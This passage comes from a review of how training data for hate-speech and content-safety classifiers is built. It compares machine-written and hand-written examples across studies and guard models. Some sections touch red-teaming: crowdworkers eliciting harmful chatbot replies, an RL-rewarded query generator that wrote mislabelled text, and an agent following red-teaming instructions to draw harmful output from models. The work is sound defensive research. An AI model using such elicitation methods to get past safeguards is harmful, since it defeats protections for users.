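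Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, started with much less data, only 1,000 social media posts, and aimed to add 30,000 texts generated by one of four small language models. They either trained the model on the posts first or gave it three examples at a time, and in half of the 16 settings they also specified which kind of group to write about. They discarded any text whose intended label didn't match the one assigned by a classifier trained on the original posts. Two annotators then read 70 of the remaining texts from each setting and judged whether a person could plausibly have written them.

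For comparison, the researchers also made 30,000 texts with crude word edits, such as swapping two words, deleting one or inserting a synonym. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five random selections of posts.

| Texts added to the 1,000 posts | Judged realistic | Hateful texts kept | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.773 |
| Copies of the same posts | – | – | 0.773 |
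| Crude word edits | – | 15,000 | 0.799 |
| T5, shown three examples | 0% | 15,000 | 0.798 |
| OPT, trained on the posts | 0% | 15,000 | 0.774 |
| Flan-T5, shown three examples | 86% | 300 | 0.774 |

The machine-written texts that helped most in training were ones that the annotators never found realistic, and they helped no more than shuffled words did. Another unrealistic set, written by OPT, gave almost no improvement. The most realistic set did no better than OPT's, but only about 300 of its hateful texts had passed the filter, so its low score may reflect a shortage of hateful examples.

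A classifier trained on only 1,000 posts can easily come to rely on accidental details, and texts that scramble those details may help even if they make no sense. A team with 50,000 good examples should not expect the same benefit from nonsensical texts. The differences are also small compared with the variation between the five selections, which was as large as 0.04 for the OPT setting.

The experiment's highest score on the ordinary test posts, 0.805, came from combining crude word edits with texts by a version of T5 that had been trained on the posts and given a target group. On HateCheck, however, that combination did worse than word edits alone for all seven groups. The same combination with OPT in place of T5 did better than word edits alone for all seven, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. For hate against immigrants, it raised F1 from 0.42 to 0.53.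 A developer choosing between the two combinations by their scores on the ordinary test posts would therefore have picked the one that generalised worse.

In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) tried to generate varied examples deliberately. They trained a language model to write harmful requests close to a chosen point in embedding space, so that they could fill sparse regions. A second model then rewrote the texts. Automatic checks required each new version to differ enough from the old one in its embedding, stay in the same category of harm and make at least one of the requested kinds of change. If a version failed, the checking model output the reasons and the second model rewrote the text again.

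Adding the machine-written texts to two public datasets improved the classifiers trained on them. The experiment only compared training with and without these texts, so it doesn't show whether the same number of human-written texts would have helped more.

### Replacing harmful examples with steered text

Deshpande and colleagues replaced harmful examples in the training data with machine-written ones, which is a harder test than adding machine-written examples to the original data. When they added synthetic examples instead, nearly every classifier scored close to its original result, because the original data compensated for the weaker synthetic examples. Many experiments that report no harm from adding synthetic text may have found none because the human-written text was still in the training data.

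Their method, activation steering, changes a language model's internal activity while it writes. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers collected 128 pairs of texts, each with one text that shows the unwanted behaviour (*x*⁺) and one that does not (*x*⁻). In the simplest version of the method, they averaged the differences between the two lists:

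*v* = average of [*h*(*x*⁺) − *h*(*x*⁻)] over all pairs

The result *v* is a direction that roughly corresponds to the behaviour. During writing, they added a multiple of it to the model's activity at every step:

*h* → *h* + *λv*

A larger *λ* pushes the model harder towards the behaviour. The researchers tried four ways of calculating *v* and seven values of *λ* for each of four behaviours, which made 112 training sets. They trained a detector on each set and compared it with one trained on texts from ordinary prompting, where the model is asked in writing for the behaviour. The results below are AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad text a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

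| Behaviour | Original data | Prompting | Best steered set | Steered sets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting or going beyond a source document | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Making up facts | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 cases, but never for toxicity, the behaviour most relevant to hate speech and abuse. Toxicity was also the hardest behaviour to steer, and raising *λ* barely made the model's output more toxic. The best-set column overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a developer can't know in advance which of the 28 sets will do best.

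Detectors trained on the original data performed best for all four behaviours, though that data too came from public datasets and not from commissioned writers. These detectors also had an advantage because the test texts came from the same datasets.

The experiment gives some direct evidence that variety matters. As *λ* rose, the model's texts usually showed more of the behaviour but became less coherent, and the set as a whole became more repetitive in seven of eight combinations of behaviour and model size. For two behaviours, the sets that showed the behaviour most strongly produced worse detectors. A combined score for strength, coherence and variety predicted the detectors' performance more consistently than strength and coherence alone, but the correlations were moderate, at most 0.49. A developer could use such a score to discard the worst sets, but it would be poor at choosing between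 two good ones.

### PersonaHate

The strongest evidence for training on machine-written hate speech comes from PersonaHate, a 2026 project in which Zhang and colleagues had language models write as different characters.

The team started with posts from a 4chan board known for extreme politics. GPT-4o read each post and described the kind of person who might have written it. After removing near-duplicates, the team had about 257,000 descriptions and added 200,000 general-purpose ones from another collection. They then selected 2,285, each time picking the description least similar to those already chosen. Eight language models were asked to write two or three sentences as each of these characters about each of 34 groups, once with positive views and once with negative views, for a total of 155,380 requests per model.

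Small open models wrote nearly all of the hate speech in PersonaHate, partly because the commercial models refused many requests. Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to 12.3% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.1% and GPT-4o-mini to 70.5%, compared with 99.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Six automatic judges labelled every text, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of them agreed that it was. About 4% of the commercial models' usable answers were hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the five open models. The published rates imply that Claude wrote roughly 800 of the 110,000 hateful texts and Llama almost 29,000. The three commercial models together wrote about 5%.

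Generating the texts cost about $120 in fees and took about 40 hours on a graphics processor. The fees come to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 67,452 texts in the final training set. They don't include the labelling, which took six judgements for each of 791,283 texts, or about 4.7 million in all.

The machine-written texts were fairly convincing. In a test of 400 texts, people thought 59% were written by humans. They rated the 400 texts 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts.

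#### Results on human-written and machine-written tests

Zhang and colleagues trained several classifiers on the final set and tested them on four benchmarks. One is the HateBench text, which language models wrote. The other three consist of posts and comments that people wrote on sites such as Twitter, Gab, Reddit and YouTube. The paper reports averages over all four, which hides a large difference between the results on machine-written and human-written text. The last column of the table is the average for the three human-written benchmarks, calculated from the paper's tables.

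| Classifier | Training data | F1 on machine-written test | Average F1 on three human-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | *Learning from the Worst* | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa | PersonaHate | 87.1 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa | *Learning from the Worst*, then PersonaHate | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| DeBERTa | PersonaHate | 88.9 | 73.7 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 13 public hate speech datasets | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | The same, then PersonaHate | 87.1 | 76.3 |

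Among classifiers of the same type, those trained on the hand-written data scored 3.4 points higher on human posts, and those trained on PersonaHate scored 7.7 points higher on machine-written text. Training DeBERTa, a newer and somewhat larger model, on PersonaHate made up the 3.4-point difference, so a team could improve results on human posts about as much by using a better model as by using the hand-written data.

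Adding PersonaHate to the training data of the classifier that had already learned from hand-written examples raised its average over all four benchmarks from 75.2 to 77.3 (the paper's introduction gives 78.1). The whole gain came from the machine-written benchmark. The classifier gained four points on one human-written benchmark and lost about as much on the other two. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had been trained on human posts, lost almost a point on human-written text, while two weaker classifiers, both versions of the toxicity detector Detoxify, gained 2.0 and 0.7 points.

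Better detection of machine-written text is still useful, since people can now use language models to produce abuse in bulk. But HateBench is a favourable test for PersonaHate because it comes from some of the same researchers, covers the same 34 groups, and also consists of short statements that language models wrote on request.

The comparison between PersonaHate and hand-written data isn't entirely fair. PersonaHate has 67,452 training texts, while *Learning from the Worst* has about 41,000. But *Learning from the Worst* began with 11 public datasets, and the classifier that Zhang's team tested may have been trained on those as well, so some of its advantage on human posts could come from found text. This concern is stronger for Cardiff-RoBERTa, which scored 90.8 on one of the three benchmarks and may have been trained on similar or identical tweets.

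A lead of 3.4 points over a few days of automatic generation is modest for a project that took 20 writers up to twelve weeks each. However, PersonaHate also relies on human writing, since its characters come partly from hundreds of thousands of real posts. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, those characters produced hateful text about three times as often as the general-purpose ones, so much of the models' direction came from people who had written abuse for their own purposes.

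These scores don't measure how well either dataset covers edge cases. The benchmarks don't separate results for quotation, reclaimed slurs or implied insults, and the researchers removed posts that annotators had called offensive but not hateful, which probably include many borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues say their automatic labels are weak on the same forms. Running both RoBERTa classifiers on HateCheck would be an easy way to look for a difference.

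#### Variety and volume

The team also varied how many models wrote the training texts and how many groups the texts covered. The averages below, again calculated from the paper's tables, are for DeBERTa on the three human-written benchmarks.

| Training texts | Models that wrote them | Groups covered | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 67.7 |
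| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 72.3 |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 72.6 |

With 10,000 texts, using eight models instead of one to write them raised the score by 5 points. A set of 10,000 texts by eight models, covering only five groups, did about as well as a set of 51,000 texts by one model that covered all 34 groups. A set of 2,000 varied texts did slightly better than 10,000 narrow ones. The paper's prose and tables give different averages for several of these sets, but in both the score rises with more models and more groups.

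This experiment suggests that a team should try a second and third language model before paying for another 40,000 texts from the first. Because every text in it is machine-written, it can't show what a ninth source made up of people would add. The result also makes it harder to interpret studies in which human data beats the output of a single model, since part of the human advantage may simply come from having many writers.

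Training on one weak spot at a time worked less well than the team's broad approach. The team picked 12 groups that a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, handled badly, and for each group trained a separate copy of the model on about 2,000 texts. Average F1 on those groups rose from 28.1 to 55.6, but training on the full set raised it to 79.9. The full set is more than 30 times larger, so variety may not explain the difference. These scores also come from the machine-written benchmark.

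### New topics

Hate speech changes with the news, and hiring and training writers takes time. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their method could quickly produce examples on new topics. They used a benchmark of six topics that older datasets hardly cover, including hostility over masks and vaccines, the riot at the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. They chose 200 of their characters and had the language models write about the six topics, which produced only 540 labelled texts, half of them hateful.

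Training on those texts raised F1 from 63.2 to 69.9 for the *Learning from the Worst* classifier, from 61.1 to 72.7 for Cardiff-RoBERTa, and from 61.0 to 76.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, the best commercial model tested, scored 69.8 without extra training. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hateful posts about age and masks, although it gave valid answers to nearly all of them.

The improvement was largest where the hand-written data was weakest. The score of the classifier trained on that data rose from 40.0 to 54.4 on hostility towards people because of their age, and from 57.1 to 70.2 on masks. A small set of texts on the right subject fixed much of a specific weakness, as it had with the emoji examples that Kirk's team commissioned, but this time no one had to write the texts.

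The experiment did not include a comparison with 540 human-written texts, which might have produced the same gain or a larger one. Some of Llama's improvement may also come from learning how the benchmark separates harsh opinion from hate, which it could have learned from any well-labelled set.

The topics were new to the classifiers, but the models that wrote the examples had probably been trained on a lot of text about masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot. All six topics date from 2022 or earlier, and the models came out later. A nickname that a forum invented last week would be a harder test. The models could write about it only if someone first explained what it meant, and the automatic judges would need the same explanation to label the results.

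## What developers of current classifiers say they train on

Most developers of classifiers in everyday use combine human and machine writing, which these experiments separate more cleanly. The developers' papers and model cards (short documents released with a model) give a rough idea of the mixture.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The team had very few real examples of either, so they had GPT-3 write some to get started. A program varied each request to GPT-3 by filling in details such as the narrator's age and the type of text.

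Early versions of OpenAI's classifier learned misleading patterns. They could treat any sentence of the form "X is hateful" as hateful, and they flagged the phrase "black women" by itself. They also flagged "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts containing that phrase were hateful. Those 21 texts came from HateCheck, a dataset designed for testing classifiers, so a good HateCheck score would be weak evidence that OpenAI's classifier works.

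To correct such errors, the team wrote sentence templates that the classifier tended to label as hateful, such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. They also used model-written examples to fix weaknesses that staff found by attacking the classifier before release. The table shows how the classifier's scores on users' texts changed as the team added data. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

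| Training data | Hate | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.326 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from users | 0.843 | 0.453 | 0.621 |

The curated texts helped with hate but hardly at all with self-harm. Labelled texts from users helped much more, though they had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. To find harmful texts efficiently, the team asked annotators to label mainly texts that the current classifier flagged or classified with low confidence. About 40% of these were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

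Adding more machine-written text made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as they had labelled texts and gave each one the label specified in its prompt. They suspect that errors in the new data were the cause. For a company in OpenAI's position, labelling well-chosen messages from its own users looks more worthwhile than writing examples by hand or generating them by machine.

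### Four current classifiers

Companies that release a classifier for others to run may lack suitable user data or may not want to use what they have. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team cites privacy and the shortage of varied harmful examples as reasons for not training directly on people's conversations with chatbots. Google's later *ShieldGemma 2* classifies images, so the 2024 version is still the current one for text.

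The table compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (released in April 2025), and the NVIDIA classifier that Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*.

| Classifier | Who or what wrote the text | Training examples | Who labelled them | What the developer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Mostly Gemini, plus some crowdworkers | 10,500 before identity swaps | Three people per text | How many of the crowdworkers' texts it used |
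| Qwen3Guard | Mostly models imitating seed prompts; people wrote some responses | Over 1.19 million | A vote among Qwen models | Who wrote the seeds, and the human share |
| Llama Guard 4 | People and models | Not given | People | All counts, and the human share |
| Nemotron 3.5 | People and models | Not given | For new image data, one person per example, plus checks | The number of hand-written prompts |

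#### Google and Alibaba

Google's team started with 134,000 candidate texts. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote 100,000 of them, following a grid of topics, uses and types of harm. For another 20,000, one model suggested how to make a batch harder or more varied, and another wrote new texts accordingly. To add variety, the team took the remaining 14,000 from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' conversations with chatbots that Anthropic released in 2022.

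The team then selected 15,000 texts for training and testing, favouring ones that differed from each other and were hard for an existing model to classify. If the crowdworkers' texts were selected at the same rate as the others, people wrote about 1,100 of the 10,500 training texts, though they labelled all of them. Later the team added copies in which a model had swapped one identity for another, and people removed the bad ones.

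At Alibaba, people also did less of the labelling. Developers collected seed prompts for each category of harm and had models write more like them, sometimes with a required keyword. The models also wrote pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as a dangerous request starting with "How to make" and the harmless "How to make a cake". Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and the results had an F1 above 0.9 when checked against a small set of human labels.

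Models also assigned the "controversial" label, which Qwen3Guard uses for edge cases. The team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe texts and one with extra unsafe texts. Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts on which the two disagreed became "controversial". This is an inexpensive way to find borderline texts, but it misses those that both classifiers misjudge in the same way, such as a backhanded compliment that both mistake for praise.

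#### Meta and NVIDIA

Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on the data from two earlier versions, plus new examples with several images and new multilingual text. "Expert human annotators" wrote some of the multilingual text, and the rest was translated from English. For one of the earlier versions, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, people wrote prompts to go with images, and Llama models wrote the replies.

Meta's classifier did not clearly improve with the new multilingual text. On Meta's own tests in seven languages other than English, its F1 was 51%, the same as Llama Guard 3's, and its recall was two points lower, at 43%. Meta also switched to a different underlying model that handles images as well as text, so these figures don't show what the annotators' writing contributed.

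NVIDIA gives the most detail about the writing itself. Singh and colleagues collected prompts to accompany images in three ways:

- A language model wrote a prompt and described a suitable image, and an annotator looked for a match.
- The annotator received an image and wrote the prompt.
- The annotator chose the category of harm, found an image and wrote the prompt.

The team expected the first method to be fastest, but it was 25–30% slower than the second because annotators struggled to find images that fitted the descriptions. Having a model write the prompts therefore saved no time, though this problem is specific to images. Under all three methods, other models wrote the chatbot's reply, and the annotator labelled the whole exchange. Reviewers returned any labels they disagreed with, and a final audit covered a random 10%.

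NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026), an article about the previous version, reports that about 10% of the training data is synthetic and that most of the rest came from people. The rest includes questions about charts and scanned documents, text from an existing safety dataset, and machine translations of English examples, so people wrote less than 90% of the data specifically for this training set. If NVIDIA counts translations as human data, one hand-written prompt could be counted in 12 languages.

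### Why the human share is hard to compare

Developers use the labels "human-written" and "synthetic" loosely. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for specialised fields, describes two of its sources, Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF, as "human-written". But one of the several earlier collections that Aegis 2.0 draws on came from AI-Assisted Red-Teaming, the automated method Google used to generate most of ShieldGemma's candidates. Conversely, *JavelinGuard* (2025), which describes a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate chatbots, lists examples written by human annotators under "synthetic data".

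Model cards can be even less specific. The card for NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* gives the collection method for two training datasets as "Hybrid: Human, Automated". NVIDIA's card for Meta's classifier, *llama guard 4 12b*, lists "human-annotated" training data, which could mean that people wrote the texts or only labelled them. Contractors may also use a chatbot to produce some of the text that a developer believes people wrote.

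ShieldGemma, ExpGuard and the IBM classifier described in *Granite Guardian* (2024) all use human-written prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. IBM paid people to label the prompts and new replies to them, with three annotators for each, but didn't commission new prompts in that phase. Any form of abuse that Anthropic's crowdworkers overlooked in 2022 could be missing from the human-written part of all three training sets.

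That text is also repetitive. The ExpGuard team started with 42,537 prompts from HH-RLHF and 30,007 from Aegis 2.0. After removing near-duplicates, they had 6,427 of the HH-RLHF prompts left (15%) and 21,734 of the Aegis 2.0 prompts (72%). The HH-RLHF share is low partly because Aegis 2.0 already contains some of the same prompts. Even so, a developer can't assume that every prompt in a large human-written dataset contains a different idea.

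Even an exact figure for the human share would show only what a developer did, which may not be what works best. Google's team presents its method partly as a way to reduce annotation work, and it chose 10,500 training examples to match the first Llama Guard, not because tests showed it was enough. Singh and colleagues list the cost of labelling and the welfare of annotators among the difficulties of building safety datasets. They use models to write material that is scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce. A company might have models write most of its data for such reasons even if hand-written data would produce a better classifier.

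Comparing finished classifiers doesn't show how much hand-written text helps either. On three benchmarks of text prompts, Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 and 0.89 for Qwen3Guard, whose training data appears to be more heavily machine-written. But the two started from different models, and NVIDIA's newly written prompts were meant to accompany images. To find out what those prompts contribute, NVIDIA would have to retrain its classifier without them and compare the two versions.

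### From seed examples to a million queries

Several teams have people write a small number of examples and then have models multiply them. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, in which a team at Apple describes a classifier with only 300 million parameters, is a good example because it covers each step:

1. Experts define the categories of harm.
2. People write seed examples for each category, with particular attention to borderline cases. The team also took existing queries from two public datasets.
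3. A language model lists variations on each concept, places them in realistic requests, and changes the style and tone.
4. A model paraphrases existing queries, for example by changing the tense.
5. Software removes examples that look mislabelled or unlike real queries, and several language models vote on the labels.

The result was a million queries, half of them safe and half unsafe. Models wrote 800,000 new queries and produced the other 200,000 by paraphrasing. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds, and it gives the number of harm categories as "X". If there were 10,000 seeds, they would make up only 1% of the total.

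A few seed examples can still have a large effect. One prompt asked a model to write music requests involving self-harm and gave the example "Give me songs for when everything feels pointless and empty." Many people might ask for that after a bad day. If the team labels it unsafe, the model may produce thousands of similar requests with the same label, and the classifier will learn to flag people who are sad and want music to match. One person's judgement about an edge case can therefore matter much more in this kind of project than in one where people write every example.

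More expansion did not always help. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with the first 100,000 generated queries but fell to 0.55 with the full million. On another benchmark, WildGuard, it fell from 0.83 to 0.78 and then rose to 0.86.

Filtering made a bigger difference. When the team kept only generated queries that resembled a small set of real ToxicChat messages, F1 on that benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.77. However, this filter could remove rare phrasings that don't appear in those real messages. The voting carries the same risk as other automatic judging, since the team drops any unsafe query that the judges fail to recognise.

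In many such projects, people check a sample of the output at the end. Apple's team relied on software and model judges for its routine checks, but in one experiment it had to read the output to find out what had gone wrong. The team had rewarded a model for writing queries that were difficult for the classifier, and was surprised when training on them brought no improvement. On reading the queries, the team found that the model had been writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa, so the classifier was often right and the intended labels were wrong. Redwood Research had much the same problem in 2022 when it tried to automate its writers' work.

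Another approach is to have people write only the difficult cases. JavelinGuard's developers took most of their material from public datasets and automatic variations, then asked annotators for borderline examples of the kind that often cause false alarms in existing classifiers. The full dataset has 120,021 examples, 75,250 of them safe. Using writers for these borderline cases seems sensible, given how often GPT-3.5's attempts at hard negatives were too easy.

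### Writing a constitution instead of examples

Some developers write no seed examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic describes classifiers trained on text that models generated from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. In tests on chemical weapons, the list of permitted content covered harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects outside the classifier's remit. Without examples generated from that list, the classifier's only harmless training examples were a fixed set of ordinary texts, and it was worse at separating dangerous requests from innocent ones.

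Astroware's team generated 1,259,451 examples from a constitution for *HaloGuard 1.0*. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless texts that come close to breaking a specific rule (hard negatives), and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. In *Learning from the Worst*, a little over half the entries are hateful. Hard negatives take as long to write by hand as harmful texts do, so a model's low cost per example matters most when a project needs 600,000 of them.

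The main weakness of this approach is that a model is unlikely to write about a kind of harm that neither the constitution nor its training covers. The first stage of *SingGuard-NSFA* also uses no seeds, but its developers spread the work across 74 open models. That may add variety, since the classifiers in the PersonaHate experiments improved when more models wrote the training texts.

### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

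A newer kind of classifier receives the policy along with each text it judges. An operator writes the policy in ordinary language, for example "Block insults about where people live, but allow insults about sports teams", and can change it without retraining the classifier. "People from Millbrook can't park" might then be unacceptable on a town's official page and fine on a comedy site. *SingGuard* and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard work this way, and Nemotron 3.5 can too if the operator supplies a policy.

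These classifiers still learn from examples during development. NVIDIA's training data includes policies from fields such as healthcare and finance, paired with the correct verdicts. According to *BARRED* (2026), the developers of DynaGuard, another such classifier, combined ordinary safety data with synthetic examples of rule-breaking. *BARRED* itself presents a method for using synthetic examples to train a classifier for one particular policy, so some developers still think it worth training on a policy instead of just supplying it to the classifier.

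An operator no longer needs a new training set for every change of policy, but still needs labelled texts to check whether the classifier applies the new rule as intended. In the earlier tests on reclaimed slurs, adding one line to ShieldGemma's policy improved its overall F1 but made it worse on derogatory posts. Someone who tested only the reclaimed uses would have missed that decline.

Results for Nemotron 3.5 also vary by policy. On one set of custom policies, having the model write out its reasoning before the verdict raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game-related policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film-related one. An operator therefore can't tell which setting is better for a policy without testing both.

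Testing takes much less text than training. If a classifier gets 80 out of 100 test texts right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is small enough to reveal a serious weakness. With 20 texts, the margin is about 18 points. At 100 texts each, testing ten kinds of edge case would take about 1,000 texts, which a few people could write and check. When the policy changes, they can often relabel the same texts instead of writing new ones.

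Hand-written text is therefore likely to be more useful to operators of these classifiers for testing than for training. Models can write the tests too, and a team short of money will probably use them. But if the same models wrote the training data, any phrasing those models don't produce will be missing from both the training data and the tests, and the classifier could still get a high score.

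## Costs and blind spots of hand-written data

Most companies could afford a thousand hand-written test texts. A training set of 40,000 is a bigger expense, because writing doesn't get faster as the set grows. The set may also have little variety for its size, since a small group often writes most of it from the same instructions.

### What projects pay

Vidgen and colleagues paid their writers £16 an hour, including for time spent in training and meetings, which was about 50% above the local living wage. Goldzycher and colleagues paid over 30 Swiss francs an hour. Larger projects often hire crowdworkers and pay them by the piece. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from chatbots, which produced 38,961 conversations. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question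 Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had crowdworkers write quiz questions about short Wikipedia passages, many of them meant to fool a model.

| Project | Task | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Writing and checking hate speech | £16 an hour |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | The same, in German | Over CHF 30 an hour |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Conversations with a chatbot | $7.50–$9.50 for five, or at least $15–$19 an hour; $20 an hour for 17 freelancers |
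| Kaushik and colleagues | Quiz questions | $0.75 for five, or about $15 an hour, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Labelling tweets | $5–$24 an hour net, depending on country and experience |
| Jin and colleagues | Checking machine-written texts | Based on a minimum of $6 an hour |

Writers' basic pay can be less than half the bill. The quiz project cost about $50,000 and took seven months. Its crowdworkers wrote just over 150,000 questions, and their basic pay comes to about $22,500. The rest must have covered things like bonuses, checks and trial runs. People wrote 50,000 of the questions to fool one of the models, but only about 13,600 of those ended up in the set of successful ones.

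### An estimate of the cost per example

The published figures for GAHD, the German dataset, allow a rough estimate of the cost per usable example, meaning any text that someone wrote or edited by hand and the team kept.

1. Seven people worked 30 hours each. The hours of the two who joined for the last round are unpublished. If they also worked 30 hours each, the total is 270 hours.
2. The team also checked about 7,200 translations and newspaper sentences. At 30 seconds each, that took 60 hours and left 210 for writing, editing and checking the hand-written texts.
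3. At CHF 30 an hour, 210 hours cost CHF 6,300.
4. The team kept about 3,700 hand-written texts, so each cost about CHF 1.70 and took just under three and a half minutes.

If checking a translation or newspaper sentence took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the cost would fall to about CHF 1.20. At 2023 exchange rates, CHF 1.70 was about $1.90, roughly a thousand times the generation fees per text in PersonaHate.

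The estimate leaves out the researchers' own time, which was considerable. In round four, for example, they checked all 1,253 edited texts themselves. The cost would also rise, to CHF 4.20 per text, if "usable" meant only the texts that fooled the classifier, about 1,500 of the 3,700. Failures take longer to find as a classifier improves, and Redwood's contractors eventually needed an average of 26 minutes to find each one, even with a tool to help them.

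If the English team's writers worked at the same pace as the German team's, their 41,255 entries took about 2,300 hours and cost about £37,000. These estimates may be too low, because three to five people checked many of the entries.

Found text isn't necessarily cheaper than hand-written text. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports that having three people label each of 9,667 tweets cost $4,930 in total, or 51 cents a tweet. At that price, each hateful tweet costs $73 in a random sample where 0.7% of tweets are hateful, the average in *HateDay*. If 40% of the texts are harmful, as they were when OpenAI's team used its classifier to choose what to label, each harmful text costs $1.28. Hand-written text is therefore cheap compared with random sampling, but not compared with well-chosen messages from a company's own users.

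### A few people's habits

About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the conversations, an average of more than 600 each. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only one identified as Hispanic. These conversations are part of HH-RLHF, so the habits of a few dozen people may have influenced every classifier trained on it.

Test sets can depend on even fewer people. Röttger et al. report that one researcher wrote most of HateCheck in three weeks and two colleagues reviewed it. A classifier's score on HateCheck therefore depends partly on how one person phrases each kind of hate.

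Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn such habits. They trained a version of BERT on three datasets of hand-written questions and sentences, none of them about abuse. In one experiment, the model predicted who had written each text. On a dataset written by 132 people, it identified the five most prolific writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.

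Geva's team then left some writers out of the training data and tested the model on their work. In one set of science questions, one person had written 24% of the examples. When the team held out groups of five less prolific writers, the model's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size.

To check whether those writers had just written harder questions, the team held out prolific writers one at a time and moved some of each writer's texts into the training data. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the rest of that writer's work rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that accuracy had been lower because the training data lacked examples of the writer's style. On the largest dataset, with over 400,000 examples by 380 people, accuracy barely changed.

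More text by more people may therefore solve the problem, but few teams that write abuse by hand can produce 400,000 examples. The English hate speech project was closer in size to the smaller datasets, and its classifier had the same problem with unfamiliar writers.

### Repetition

Writers who run short of ideas reuse old ones. In the last round of GAHD, people could still write texts from scratch, but many of the texts they produced were edited versions of each other with the opposite label.

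Trying to fool a classifier may reduce repetition. Goldzycher and colleagues cite research in which model-in-the-loop writing produced more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than ordinary writing, which makes sense because a writer who sees a phrase fail has a reason to try another. But writers also have a reason to reuse phrases that work, as the English team found with templates, and a bonus for each success makes reuse more tempting.

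Writers also imitate the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined 14 language benchmarks and found that these examples often followed clear patterns, which the writers then copied. Models trained on such data can score well by learning the patterns but may do worse on texts that lack them. The paper recommends giving each writer a different random selection of examples from a growing pool.

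Another remedy is to assign topics. *APEACH* (2022) paid crowdworkers to write hateful and harmless text, and gave them topic prompts so that they would cover more subjects. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* instead mixed sources, using machine-written text to cover more topics and human-written text for nuance and rare cases. This split is plausible, but it rests on the practitioner's judgement rather than a measured comparison.

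### How instructions limit what writers find

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, argue that instructions limit which harms a project can find. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that were automated. Some organisers asked participants only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single field, such as medicine. Definitions of harm ranged from none at all to detailed descriptions of each category. If a project finds no harm of a certain kind, that may be because the organisers never asked for it.

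Feffer's team then ran an experiment with an AI agent in place of people. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The agent followed each version to try to get harmful text from five language models, and another model judged the replies.

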